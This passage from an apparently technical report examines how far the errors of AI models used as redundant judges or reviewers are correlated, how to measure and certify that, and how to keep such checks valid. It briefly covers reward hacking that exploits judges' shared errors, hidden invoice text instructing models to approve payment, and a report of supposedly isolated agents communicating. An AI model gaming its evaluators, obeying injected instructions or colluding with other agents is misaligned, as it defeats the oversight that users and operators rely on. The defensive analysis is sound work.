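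The coding experiment by Nogueira and colleagues seems to contradict this, because stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The overlap score was 0.80 for the least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.40 for the most similar pair, two weak models. With ten ordinary tests per problem, these scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.27 and 0.80.

The two results may both be right. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed widely in accuracy, with 80% and 45% of their retained programs fully correct. Their low overlap therefore doesn't show that two strong models differ. The coding score also applies only to problems where each program fails at least one test, so it measures whether two faulty programs have similar faults, not whether two models tend to fail on the same problems.

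Tests of newer models don't settle the question either:

- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* measured an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one, for 15 models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, found correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65 among five models on 500 everyday calculations.
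- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.90 within a weaker group. With 62 tasks, the 95% interval for the 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.36.
- *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement beyond chance rose from 0.056 between models from 2024 to 0.178 between models from 2026. But it measured judgements on which readers differ, not errors, and nearly all its 2026 models were closed commercial systems, unlike those from 2024.

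There is strong evidence that current models' errors are correlated, but only moderate evidence at best that the correlation grows with ability. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the apparent growth, as with the leaderboard results described earlier.

Even if the trend is real, better models may still fail together less often. Two models that each err on 20% of tasks, with a ρ of 0.3, both fail on 8.8% of tasks. If their error rates fall to 5% and ρ rises to 0.5, both fail on 2.6%. However, that is about ten times the rate expected under independence, compared with about twice for the weaker models. A buyer who assumes independence would therefore underestimate joint failures by a larger factor with the better models.

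### How a measurement can mislead

A wrong answer key can make correct answers look like shared errors. The simplest remedy is to read the joint failures, which are usually few. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different companies all gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. The researchers examined all six and judged only four to be real shared errors. One of those four is also doubtful, because the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram.

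Mistakes in the answer key don't explain every high correlation between models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities, and found an average correlation of 0.83 between their errors. A few extreme quantities inflated that figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

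Scoring rules can have the same effect as a wrong key. Herambourg and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched their calculator's displayed result exactly after rounding. On one savings question, the calculator gave $53,892.27 and the program marked $53,890.45 as wrong. About 35% of errors involved rounding, so some of the correlation between the models may reflect a shared habit of rounding too early. Such errors would matter to an accountant but not to someone who wants a rough figure. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, an early grading program looked for the first letter of the answer and misread long replies. Correcting it changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

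Public test questions can make joint failures look rarer, because both models may have memorised the answers. Suppose two independent models each err on 10% of new questions, but both have memorised the same half of the test. They will fail together on 0.5% of the test, compared with 1% of new questions. Memorisation will also raise ρ from zero to about 0.05, so the pair will look more reliable but less independent. In the forecasting study, the researcher flagged 27% of the questions because all three models were correct and extremely confident, which suggests that they had seen the outcomes. Removing those questions hardly changed the correlation.

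Adding easy tasks to a test lowers two models' joint failure rate. It also raises ρ, because a mix of easy and hard tasks raises ρ by itself, as the first section showed. If two independent models each err on 20% of 1,000 tasks, adding 9,000 tasks that neither gets wrong cuts their joint failure rate from 4% to 0.4% and raises ρ from zero to 0.18. These figures mislead only when the test's mix of tasks differs from the mix in use.

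Test settings can also affect the result. Kohli found almost the same correlation after rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or making the answers more random. But when the judges reasoned step by step, the average correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456. An assessor who tested the models without reasoning would therefore have underestimated the dependence between judges that use it.

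The way a test is run can also produce error patterns unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that one model's errors on different questions appeared linked when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. The links disappeared when the answers were drawn independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one small model. If two models favour option C when they guess, they will seem to share misconceptions, so an assessor using multiple-choice questions should rotate the options.

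Multiple-choice questions may hide joint failures altogether. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested a group of models on 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. The models never all got the same multiple-choice question wrong, but they all failed 10 of the 79 when they had to write their own answers. Some of that difference could come from the grading, since a panel of five language models marked the written answers. But a model can also pick the right option by luck or elimination, which it can't do when it writes a bug fix.

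## Estimating shared errors before deployment and without correct answers

Counting two models' joint failures requires correct answers, which are often unavailable. A company may have thousands of old bug fixes that no one has checked, and models already produce proofs and software that would take experts months to verify. An assessor can still compare the two models' answers. This can prove that the models share some errors and suggest which pairs share fewer, but it can't put a useful upper limit on their joint failure rate.

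### What agreement rules out

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes how disagreement between judges rules out some possible results, while complete agreement rules out none. Suppose two judges each mark 100 programs as correct or faulty. If they disagree on 60, exactly one of them is wrong about each of those 60, so at least one judge made 30 or more errors. If they agree on all 100, they could share any number of errors from 0 to 100.

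*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same reasoning to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for a group of AI judges, and a program works out which combinations of accuracies are compatible with their verdicts. If every judge meets the minimum in none of these combinations, at least one judge must fall short, and the alarm goes off. It never gives a false alarm, but it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistakes.

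Agreement is still some evidence of correctness, because models that are wrong often give different wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, one model produced 12 candidate answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Picking the most common candidate gave the right answer on 37% of the problems. Picking the candidate favoured by a panel of four models from different companies raised this to 57%, the highest score possible because the remaining problems had no correct candidate. The panel never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to these problems, but it did on 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question.

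Other studies found agreement less reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed older OpenAI models' answers to the same questions over 50 runs. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. This result concerns one model's agreement with itself, but a smaller check found that some GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts' consensus.

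The strength of agreement between models as evidence of a correct answer therefore varies widely between tasks, and an assessor needs correct answers to measure it on a new task.

### Errors that every judge makes

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error shared by all judges cannot be detected from their scores alone. The paper treats each score as the sum of the work's true quality, the judge's general harshness or leniency, and the judge's error on that piece of work. If we add some amount to the quality of a piece of work and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same.

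In this invented example, two judges score a long report and a short one out of ten. Either explanation fits the scores exactly.

| | Long report | Short report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A's score | 8 | 5 |
| Judge B's score | 7 | 6 |
| First explanation: true quality | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| First explanation: errors of A and B | +0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| Second explanation: true quality | 5.5 | 7.5 |
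| Second explanation: errors of A and B | +2.5 and +1.5 | −2.5 and −1.5 |

The judges may be making small errors that cancel out, or they may both be overrating long reports and preferring the worse report. They disagree by the same amount in either case, so measuring their disagreement doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Adding judges doesn't help either. Suppose each judge's error is a common part c plus a personal part u, where the personal parts are independent and equally variable. For J judges:

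variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J−1)/J

Averaging over a large panel cancels the errors specific to each member but doesn't reduce the error they all share, and that shared error doesn't show up in their disagreement.

Selecting drafts by score makes the judges' shared errors more harmful. If a writer model produces K drafts and the panel picks the one with the highest average score, the panel will tend to pick a draft that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that, if very large errors are rare enough, the expected overrating has an upper bound that grows with √(log K). Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises that bound by 73%. Measurements on ordinary drafts may therefore underestimate the shared errors in drafts selected for approval.

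Only outside information or extra assumptions can separate quality from errors the judges share. Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor, such as a set of tests or a judge kept out of the panel. One imperfect anchor isn't enough, because its mistakes look like errors the whole panel shares. If the anchor undervalues a report, every judge appears to overrate it. Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, but someone has to justify that assumption of independence too.

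Good anchors are hardest to find for tasks without known correct answers. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families as anchors, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. The researchers also tried to certify a limit on the panel's error for the mathematics problems, with exact answers as one of the anchors. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was valid but too loose to be informative. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

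Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, tries to estimate how far the anchors share the judges' errors instead of assuming they don't. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors, and it assumes that all error common to the judges comes from a single source. It counts a bias as quality if it affects judges and anchors equally, so human raters who believe that glass flows, for example, would not expose the same belief in a panel of models. Two real panels, one of people and one of models from six providers, both failed Sunkavalli's preliminary check of the method's assumptions.

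### Judging a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove some shared errors from the models' verdicts alone. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one of the two is true, so if two models each accept both, the assessor knows they have accepted the same false claim without needing to know which one it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the "consistency floor", a lower limit on the rate of false agreement.

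In their illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the assessor can certify a shared error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models agree only on the false one, and the assessor cannot tell this from agreement on the truth. To complete the example, suppose the models agree only on the true claim in 80 of the remaining pairs and accept no claim in common in the last 10.

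| Claims that both models accept | Pairs | Actual false agreements | False agreements possible without an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | 6 | Exactly 6 |
| Only one of the claims | 84 | 4 | 0 to 84 |
| Neither claim | 10 | 0 | None |

The true rate of false agreement is 10%, but the assessor can only place it between 6% and 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true in any of the 84 pairs would not change any verdict.

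The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on statements of fact, questions about short passages and claims about film reviews. The models tended to say yes too readily, which makes contradictions more common, so the researchers adjusted for this. After the adjustment, on the hardest material, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could certify at least 11% as false without an answer key. On simple statements of fact, fewer than 3% were false.

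The method works worst on consistent models. A model that always accepts one claim and rejects the other never contradicts itself, even if it picks the wrong one every time. Gorbett and colleagues saw this when they replaced the models' answers with probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activity. Training the probes on both claims in each pair had encouraged consistency. On questions about passages, the floor for one kind of probe covered only 5% of false agreements. In 73% of the false agreements, both probes had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

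A floor of zero can therefore mean either that two models share no errors or that they share many but make them consistently. A developer could lower the floor by training models to contradict themselves less, without making them more accurate. The researchers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning, and models that reason before answering may contradict themselves less often.

The method also needs pairs of claims that are exact opposites, such as "this fix charges a repeated payment once" and "this fix does not charge a repeated payment once." "This fix is safe" and "this fix is fast" would not work, because both could be true. If they are, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

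A certificate needs an upper limit on shared errors, but this limit is a lower one. Suppose a developer claims that two models falsely agree on at most 2% of a set of false claims. A lower limit of 6% would disprove this, but a lower limit of 1% wouldn't confirm it, because the true rate could still be above 2%.

The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's error rate from the pattern of agreement. It assumes that, given the correct answer, the judges err independently, so an assessor who used it to certify independence would be assuming the conclusion. If the judges share errors, their agreement on a false claim counts as evidence that the claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. On film reviews, the actual rate exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

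### Whether a different family can replace a measurement

If no one can measure shared errors on a task, a developer may choose models from different families, hoping they share fewer errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether they do, using data with known answers. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation was also lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

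The benefit was so small because a lower correlation reduces only one part of the joint error rate in the first section's formula. The other part, the rate expected by chance, is the product of the two models' own error rates. When the researchers repeated the first comparison using only the three families with several models each, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, but the part expected by chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%.

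Individual pairs differed far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation could even lead to more false agreement. On the passage questions, that pair's models were less accurate, so they falsely agreed on 12.8% of false claims, compared with 6.3% for the best pair.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* similarly found that, among 15 small models, those from the same family did not have detectably more correlated errors than the rest.

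This is good evidence that choosing models from different families is no substitute for measuring their shared errors. We can conclude less from it about stronger forms of separation, because the five families in the experiment probably learned from much of the same web text, and nobody chose their data or objectives to make them differ.

### Finding the false agreements

Even without a reliable rate, a company could reduce the damage by checking the most doubtful claims that both models accepted. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank these claims using both models' internal activity. They scored it by how often it ranked a false agreement above a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

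| Method | Correct answers it needs | Score with the first kind of probe | Score with the second kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | From the task itself | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector trained on other datasets | From other tasks | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Ranking by the less confident probe | None beyond those used to train the probes | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector was much less useful on new data. With the first kind of probe, it did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 tests on such data, and its lowest score was 0.11. A reviewer who followed that test's ranking would have started with the claims least likely to be wrong. Checking the claims that the less confident probe was least sure about worked better than using a detector trained on other data.

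Examining two models together did not help detect their shared errors. A detector that used only the better model did slightly better than the joint one, and a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better still, at 0.90. The shared errors had no signature that appeared only when both models were read together, so a more accurate check is the most promising way to find them.

The correlation between two models' errors on one task can be a poor guide to their correlation on another. This is a serious problem for work that people can't verify, because an assessor who measures the models on tasks that people can check has to assume that the result holds for harder ones. Across the datasets in this experiment, the average error correlation ranged from 0.19 on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions to 0.43 on film reviews, for largely the same models. Since the correlation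 more than doubled between two ordinary tasks, an assessor has little reason to expect it to stay the same on research that no person can follow.

Some correct answers become available later, which partly solves the problem of not having them at the start. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a faulty bug fix may eventually charge a customer twice. A company that records both models' verdicts can then count the cases both got wrong, though it will miss any that nobody notices.

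### Predicting shared errors from unrelated answers

Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, described earlier, uses file compression to compare how models write. It draws on about 190,000 answers, 50 from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests.

Let C(x) be the compressed size of one answer, C(y) that of another, and C(xy) that of the two joined together. The distance between them is:

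(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes on their own. If they compress to 1,800 bytes together, the distance is 0.67. If they share so many patterns that the joint file takes only 1,300 bytes, the distance is 0.25.

To remove the effects of length and byte frequency, the researchers shuffled the bytes in each answer and measured the distance again. They used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones, then kept only the difference between the real and predicted distances, which reflects the order and structure of the text.

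For each pair of models, the researchers counted shared wrong answers on ten families of benchmarks and corrected for the number expected by chance. They then calculated the partial rank correlation between this corrected count and how differently the two models write, holding accuracy and similarity of meaning constant. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), meaning that pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmark families, but each family's own interval excluded zero on only four.

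The relationship is real but weak. Squaring −0.216 suggests that the measure accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. If the data followed a bell curve, a developer who chose the more different of two otherwise similar pairs would pick the one with fewer shared errors about 57% of the time. The result also depends on how the researchers measured similarity of meaning. The average weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger measures. It strengthened to between −0.25 and −0.34 when they removed each model's typical level, leaving only what was particular to each pair.

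Small advantages add up when a developer can choose from many groups, and there are 501,942 ways to pick five of the 38 models. Tieman and Markou compared the 200 groups with the most varied writing with other groups of similar accuracy. The selected groups had 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others, which is the reduction of about a tenth mentioned earlier. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. When the researchers required four of the five models to agree, the selected groups answered fewer questions and had no advantage in wrong answers at the same rate of answering.

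Tieman and Markou also tried PhyloLM, a method that infers models' ancestry from their answers. On the 30 models they could still run, it added nothing to their own measure's predictions of shared errors. This fits the evidence from provenance tests that ancestry is a poor guide to behaviour.

This measure could help a company choose which reviewer models to test. Suppose the company has eight candidates with similar accuracy but can afford to test only three properly. It could collect a few thousand everyday answers from each candidate and from the writer model, drop the five candidates that write most like the writer, and test the other three. The company would still need to know that the candidates are about equally accurate.

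The measure can't support a certificate because it ranks pairs of models without giving a joint failure rate. Its scores also depend on which other models are compared, so adding a model would change them, and an assessor couldn't set a fixed pass mark. Labelled tests could be used to translate scores into rates, but two pairs with the same score would still have very different rates. All the evidence so far comes from exam-style questions with short answers, not from one model reviewing another's code.

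## Writing the certificate and keeping it valid

A ceiling on joint failures has to come from tests with known answers, but to trust a certificate, a buyer also needs reasons to believe that the tests resembled real work, that their answer keys were right and that the models in use are the ones the assessor tested. Engineers set out these reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence. They call it a safety case when the claim is that a system is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers often draw them as diagrams.

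### An assurance case for two invoice checkers

In this invented example, a company receives 100,000 invoices a month. About 2,000 are faulty, for instance because a supplier billed twice for one delivery. Models A and B, from different developers, each read every invoice separately, and the company pays any invoice that neither model flags. A joint failure is a faulty invoice that both models pass.

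The company first has to decide how many joint failures it can accept. If each one costs £500 and the company can bear losses of £12,000 a month, it can accept 24 a month, or 1.2% of faulty invoices. This step is easy to leave out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a target of 1 in 10,000 in its worked safety case and lists the lack of any derivation for that number as an open problem.

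The assessor then breaks the main claim into smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor tested the models now in use | Version numbers and settings | A supplier updates a model without renaming it |
| Neither model is a copy of the other | Weight tests, contracts and training records | Someone disguised a common origin |
| The test invoices resemble real ones | A random sample of last year's known faults | Faults that nobody noticed are missing |
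| The answer key is right | Accountants check the joint failures and a sample of the rest | The accountants share a mistaken rule |
| Both models pass at most 1.2% of faulty invoices | A count of joint failures | The models behave differently in tests |
| Neither model influences the other's verdict | Access controls and message logs | A channel that nobody monitors |

Engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why an assessor included or dismissed each one, and which assumptions that decision relied on. For example, if the assessor dismissed the worry about unnoticed faults because the company had a thorough yearly audit, a reviewer should reconsider that worry when the company cuts the audit.

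The provenance audit directly supports only the second claim, but it also helps the assessor recognise when a later change creates a new common cause.

### How engineering standards give partial credit

Safety engineers often give redundant equipment partial credit with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. A component with failure rate λ fails independently at rate (1−β)λ and from common causes at rate βλ. Suppose two sensors each fail on 1% of demands and β is 5%. Both fail on 0.05% of demands from common causes and on about 0.01% by coincidence. The total of 0.06% is six times the rate expected under independence.

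IEC 61508, the safety standard for industrial electronics, lets engineers estimate β from a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separate cabling, different technologies and staff training. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, report that the answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing equipment and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

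These numbers depend heavily on judgement. In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) point out that the standard doesn't explain how it assigns points to each question. Their own method has a similar weakness. In their example, a pressure-protection system gets a β of 5.6% because they rate the industry's safety culture as strong. If they had rated it as poor, the same answers would have given 16.8%.

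Maintenance records suggest that the usual values are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. All the new values exceed the checklist's 10% maximum.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their model, each shared component, such as a base model or a tool, has some chance of making both systems miss a fault. Adding more auditors with the same components cannot bring the rate of missed faults below the rate those components cause. They acknowledge that the model predicts no correlation between systems with no shared components, although hard inputs can make such systems fail together.

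The two frontier models in *FinGREAT* shared 27 of their 35 errors, which corresponds to a β of about 77% in this β model. A checklist whose maximum β is 10% would therefore greatly overstate the pair's independence.

The checklist also wasn't meant for a model's learned errors. A 2025 IEC draft describes the method as covering common causes related to hardware, whereas learned errors are closer to design faults. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, explains that IEC 61508 treats design faults as impossible to quantify and instead rates, from 1 to 4, the care taken to avoid them. Redundancy can raise the rating to at most one level above that of the weakest component, so two components rated 2 can together be rated 3, and adding a third doesn't raise the rating further. The one-level increase requires an analysis showing "sufficient independence".

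ISO 26262, the standard for vehicle electronics, has a similar rule. Carmakers can develop two redundant parts to a lower safety level than a single part would need, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both keep the original level. Engineers justify the lower level with a dependent failure analysis, which Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, in *Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs*, describe in roughly these steps:

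1. List the parts that have to be independent.
2. Look for single causes that could make several of them fail, such as a shared clock or power supply.
3. Trace how each cause could reach both parts.
4. Add a measure that prevents the failure or detects it.
5. Test the measure and judge the remaining risk.

An assessor could follow the same steps for two AI models, starting from the list of common causes described earlier. The last step is the difficult one. Young and Walker (2018) note that ISO 26262 lists seven groups of causes but that it is much harder to quantify how much dependence is acceptable.

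Proposals for redundant AI in cars haven't solved this. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) suggests using different models, training data and teams. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate network for each type of sensor but leaves verifying their independence to future work. These networks also feed into one shared stage, where a single error could affect everything.

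### Which number the certificate may state

The invoice company's assessor tests both models on 3,000 faulty invoices. Model A misses 120 (4%), model B misses 90 (3%) and both miss the same 24 (0.8%). The estimated error correlation ρ is 0.2. For this example, assume that its upper 95% confidence limit is 0.3. The formula from the first section then gives:

0.04 × 0.03 + 0.3 × √(0.04 × 0.96) × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.0012 + 0.0100 = 1.12%

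| Assumption | Joint failure rate | Faulty invoices paid each month | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 0.12% | 2.4 | £1,200 |
| ρ is at its upper limit of 0.3 | 1.12% | 22 | £11,200 |
| No credit for independence | 3% | 60 | £30,000 |

The certificate may state the 1.2% ceiling, because the measured limit of about 1.1% is below it. It can't state 0.12%, because the test found 24 joint failures and independent models would have had only about 3.6. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes reporting the ratio of the observed joint failure rate to the rate expected under independence, which is 6.7 for this pair. This means that B misses 20% of the faulty invoices that A misses, compared with 3% of all faulty invoices.

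An assessor who has tested each model separately but never counted their joint failures can support only the 3% figure, even after a flawless provenance audit. That figure assumes that A misses every fault that B misses, so the company would be paying for a second model with no demonstrated benefit. Allowing for sampling error in B's test would raise the figure to about 3.6%.

The calculation with ρ treats the 4% and 3% error rates as exact. The assessor can avoid that assumption by using the joint failures directly: 24 in 3,000 also gives an upper limit of about 1.1%. The certificate should therefore rely on the direct count and include ρ so that buyers can compare this pair with others.

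All these figures apply only to invoices like those in the test. If the test contained no invoices in Polish, the certificate can't even promise 3% for them, because nobody has measured B's error rate in Polish. Fraudsters need separate treatment too, because they could hide text in an invoice that instructs any model reading it to approve payment. The certificate might read:

> Model A, version 4.2, and model B, version 7.0, separately check the company's supplier invoices, using the attached prompts and tools. With 95% confidence, at most 1.2% of faulty invoices pass both models. This limit applies to invoices in English with last year's mix of faults. It does not cover deliberate attempts to manipulate the models. The certificate lasts for twelve months unless one of the attached conditions ends it sooner.

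### Keeping the models apart in use

The test measured shared errors while the models worked separately, so the result holds only if they also work separately in use. This condition, called operational independence, means that neither model influences the other's work. *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, from exida, explains that the vehicle standard's definition of independence likewise rules out cascading failures.

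Developers can't assume that their models are isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

The invoice company should give each model its own login and storage, and record each verdict before anyone can show it to the other model. The assessor can plant a harmless, distinctive phrase in one model's files and check whether it appears in the other's output. If the models do communicate, the certificate should lapse even if joint failures remain rare, because the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

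A shared tool can cause two models to miss the same information even if they never communicate. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web records in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. Those records could be authentic and still leave out the rest of the page. If one program extracts invoice text for both models and stops after ten pages, both will miss a duplicate charge on page twelve. The logs should therefore show that each model received the whole document.

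### What ends the certificate

| Change | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of either model, or further training | The new version makes different errors | Repeat the joint test |
| A new data supplier for either developer | Both models may start learning from the same material | Update the list of common causes, and retest any model trained on the new data |
| New prompts, tools or reasoning settings | These can change each model's errors and how far they overlap | Repeat the joint test |
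| A shift in the inputs | Invoices that both models find hard may become more common | Recalculate the rate, or retest if the invoices are of a new kind |
| Contact between the models | One model can pass its mistake to the other | Suspend the certificate and close the channel |

A retest takes fairly little work because the answer key already exists. But the assessor has to withhold the test invoices from both developers, or a new version may have been trained on them.

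A shift in inputs is easy to overlook because the models stay the same. Suppose foreign-currency invoices made up 150 of the 3,000 in the test but 12 of the 24 joint failures. If their share of faulty invoices rises from 5% to 20%, the joint failure rate rises from 0.8% to 1.9%, well above the ceiling. The company should therefore track the share of each main type of invoice.

For the same reason, another company can't use the certificate. Hauge and colleagues found no common cause failures in certain groups of equipment at some oil and gas installations, but an excessive share at others.

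### Sampling after deployment

Joint failures raise no alarm, so the company has to search for them. Random checks alone are slow. At a joint failure rate of 0.8%, about 16 of the roughly 98,000 invoices the company pays each month are faulty, so a person would have to check about 6,000 to find one.

Planting known faults is faster. Each quarter, the assessor could add 1,000 faulty invoices, modelled on recent real ones, to the normal queue and block their payment afterwards. A withdrawal rule, fixed in advance, might be:

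- If both models pass 13 or more of the same planted invoices, the company suspends the certificate and checks invoices by hand until a larger test is complete.
- If both pass 19 or more, the assessor withdraws the certificate.

| True joint failure rate | Expected joint failures | Chance of at least 13 | Chance of at least 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.2% | 12 | 42% | 4% |
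| 1.8% | 18 | 91% | 44% |
| 2.4% | 24 | Over 99% | 87% |

Crossing the higher threshold is strong evidence that the rate exceeds 1.2%, but that threshold alone would usually leave a pair with a rate of 1.8% in use for another quarter. The lower threshold catches such a pair about nine times in ten, but it would also cause an unnecessary suspension about once every four years for a pair still performing at 0.8%.

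People can only plant faults of kinds they already know about, so the company should continue some random checks. If these reveal a new kind of joint failure, people should check similar invoices by hand until the assessor has tested that kind. Someone other than the operator should also investigate the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has similarly asked AI companies to keep systematic logs and to have independent researchers investigate serious incidents, or at least review the investigations.

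### Who could issue it

No existing scheme is an obvious fit for such a certificate. The IEC writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed in November 2026. According to the IEC (2026), the new Part 1 clarifies how the standard applies to AI, but its AI requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis, and it refers engineers elsewhere for guidance. The new Part 2 adds requirements on common cause failures.

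Standards written specifically for AI come closer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report, includes redundancy and diversity among its methods for reducing risk. A more detailed successor was still in draft in April 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models in cars and is used alongside ISO 26262, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. The European Union's AI Act mentions redundancy as one way to make high-risk systems robust. None of these appears to set a limit on the joint failures of two AI models or give a procedure for measuring them.

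Ghanem and Al-Bander note that professional codes and ISO/IEC 42006, which covers bodies that certify AI management systems, regulate who controls the auditor but not whether an AI auditor shares components with the system it checks. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. But Ghanem points out that two organisations could meet all three requirements while using the same AI model.

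An assessor could run the joint test without seeing either model's weights, but would need fixed versions of both models, the company's real invoices and reliable answers to check the models' output against. The company that uses the models can supply most of this, so it could commission a test without waiting for two rival developers to open their records. Checking the provenance claims does require those records. The assessor also needs advance notice of updates, the right to return and the freedom to announce the certificate's withdrawal without anyone's consent.

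Current investigations offer less than this. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* says an agreement with the company limited which questions they could examine.

Who pays the assessor matters as much as access. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, audited companies pay the organisations that do most outside audits of algorithms today. Their top grade for auditor independence goes to auditors who have enforceable rights of access and are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. For the invoice checkers, an insurer that covers the losses could pay the assessor. The insurer would lose money if the stated rate were too low, whereas the developers would gain sales.

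Assessors who use AI can introduce the problem they are supposed to measure. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit by its weakest aspect, so even an auditor with no financial ties gets a low grade for using a model from the same family as the one under audit. They calculate that a typical internal audit of this kind would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure depends mostly on their assumptions that the auditing model shares 90% of its misses with the audited one and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The concern still applies to the invoice test, so if a model helps prepare the answer key, accountants should check a random sample of the invoices that all three models accept.
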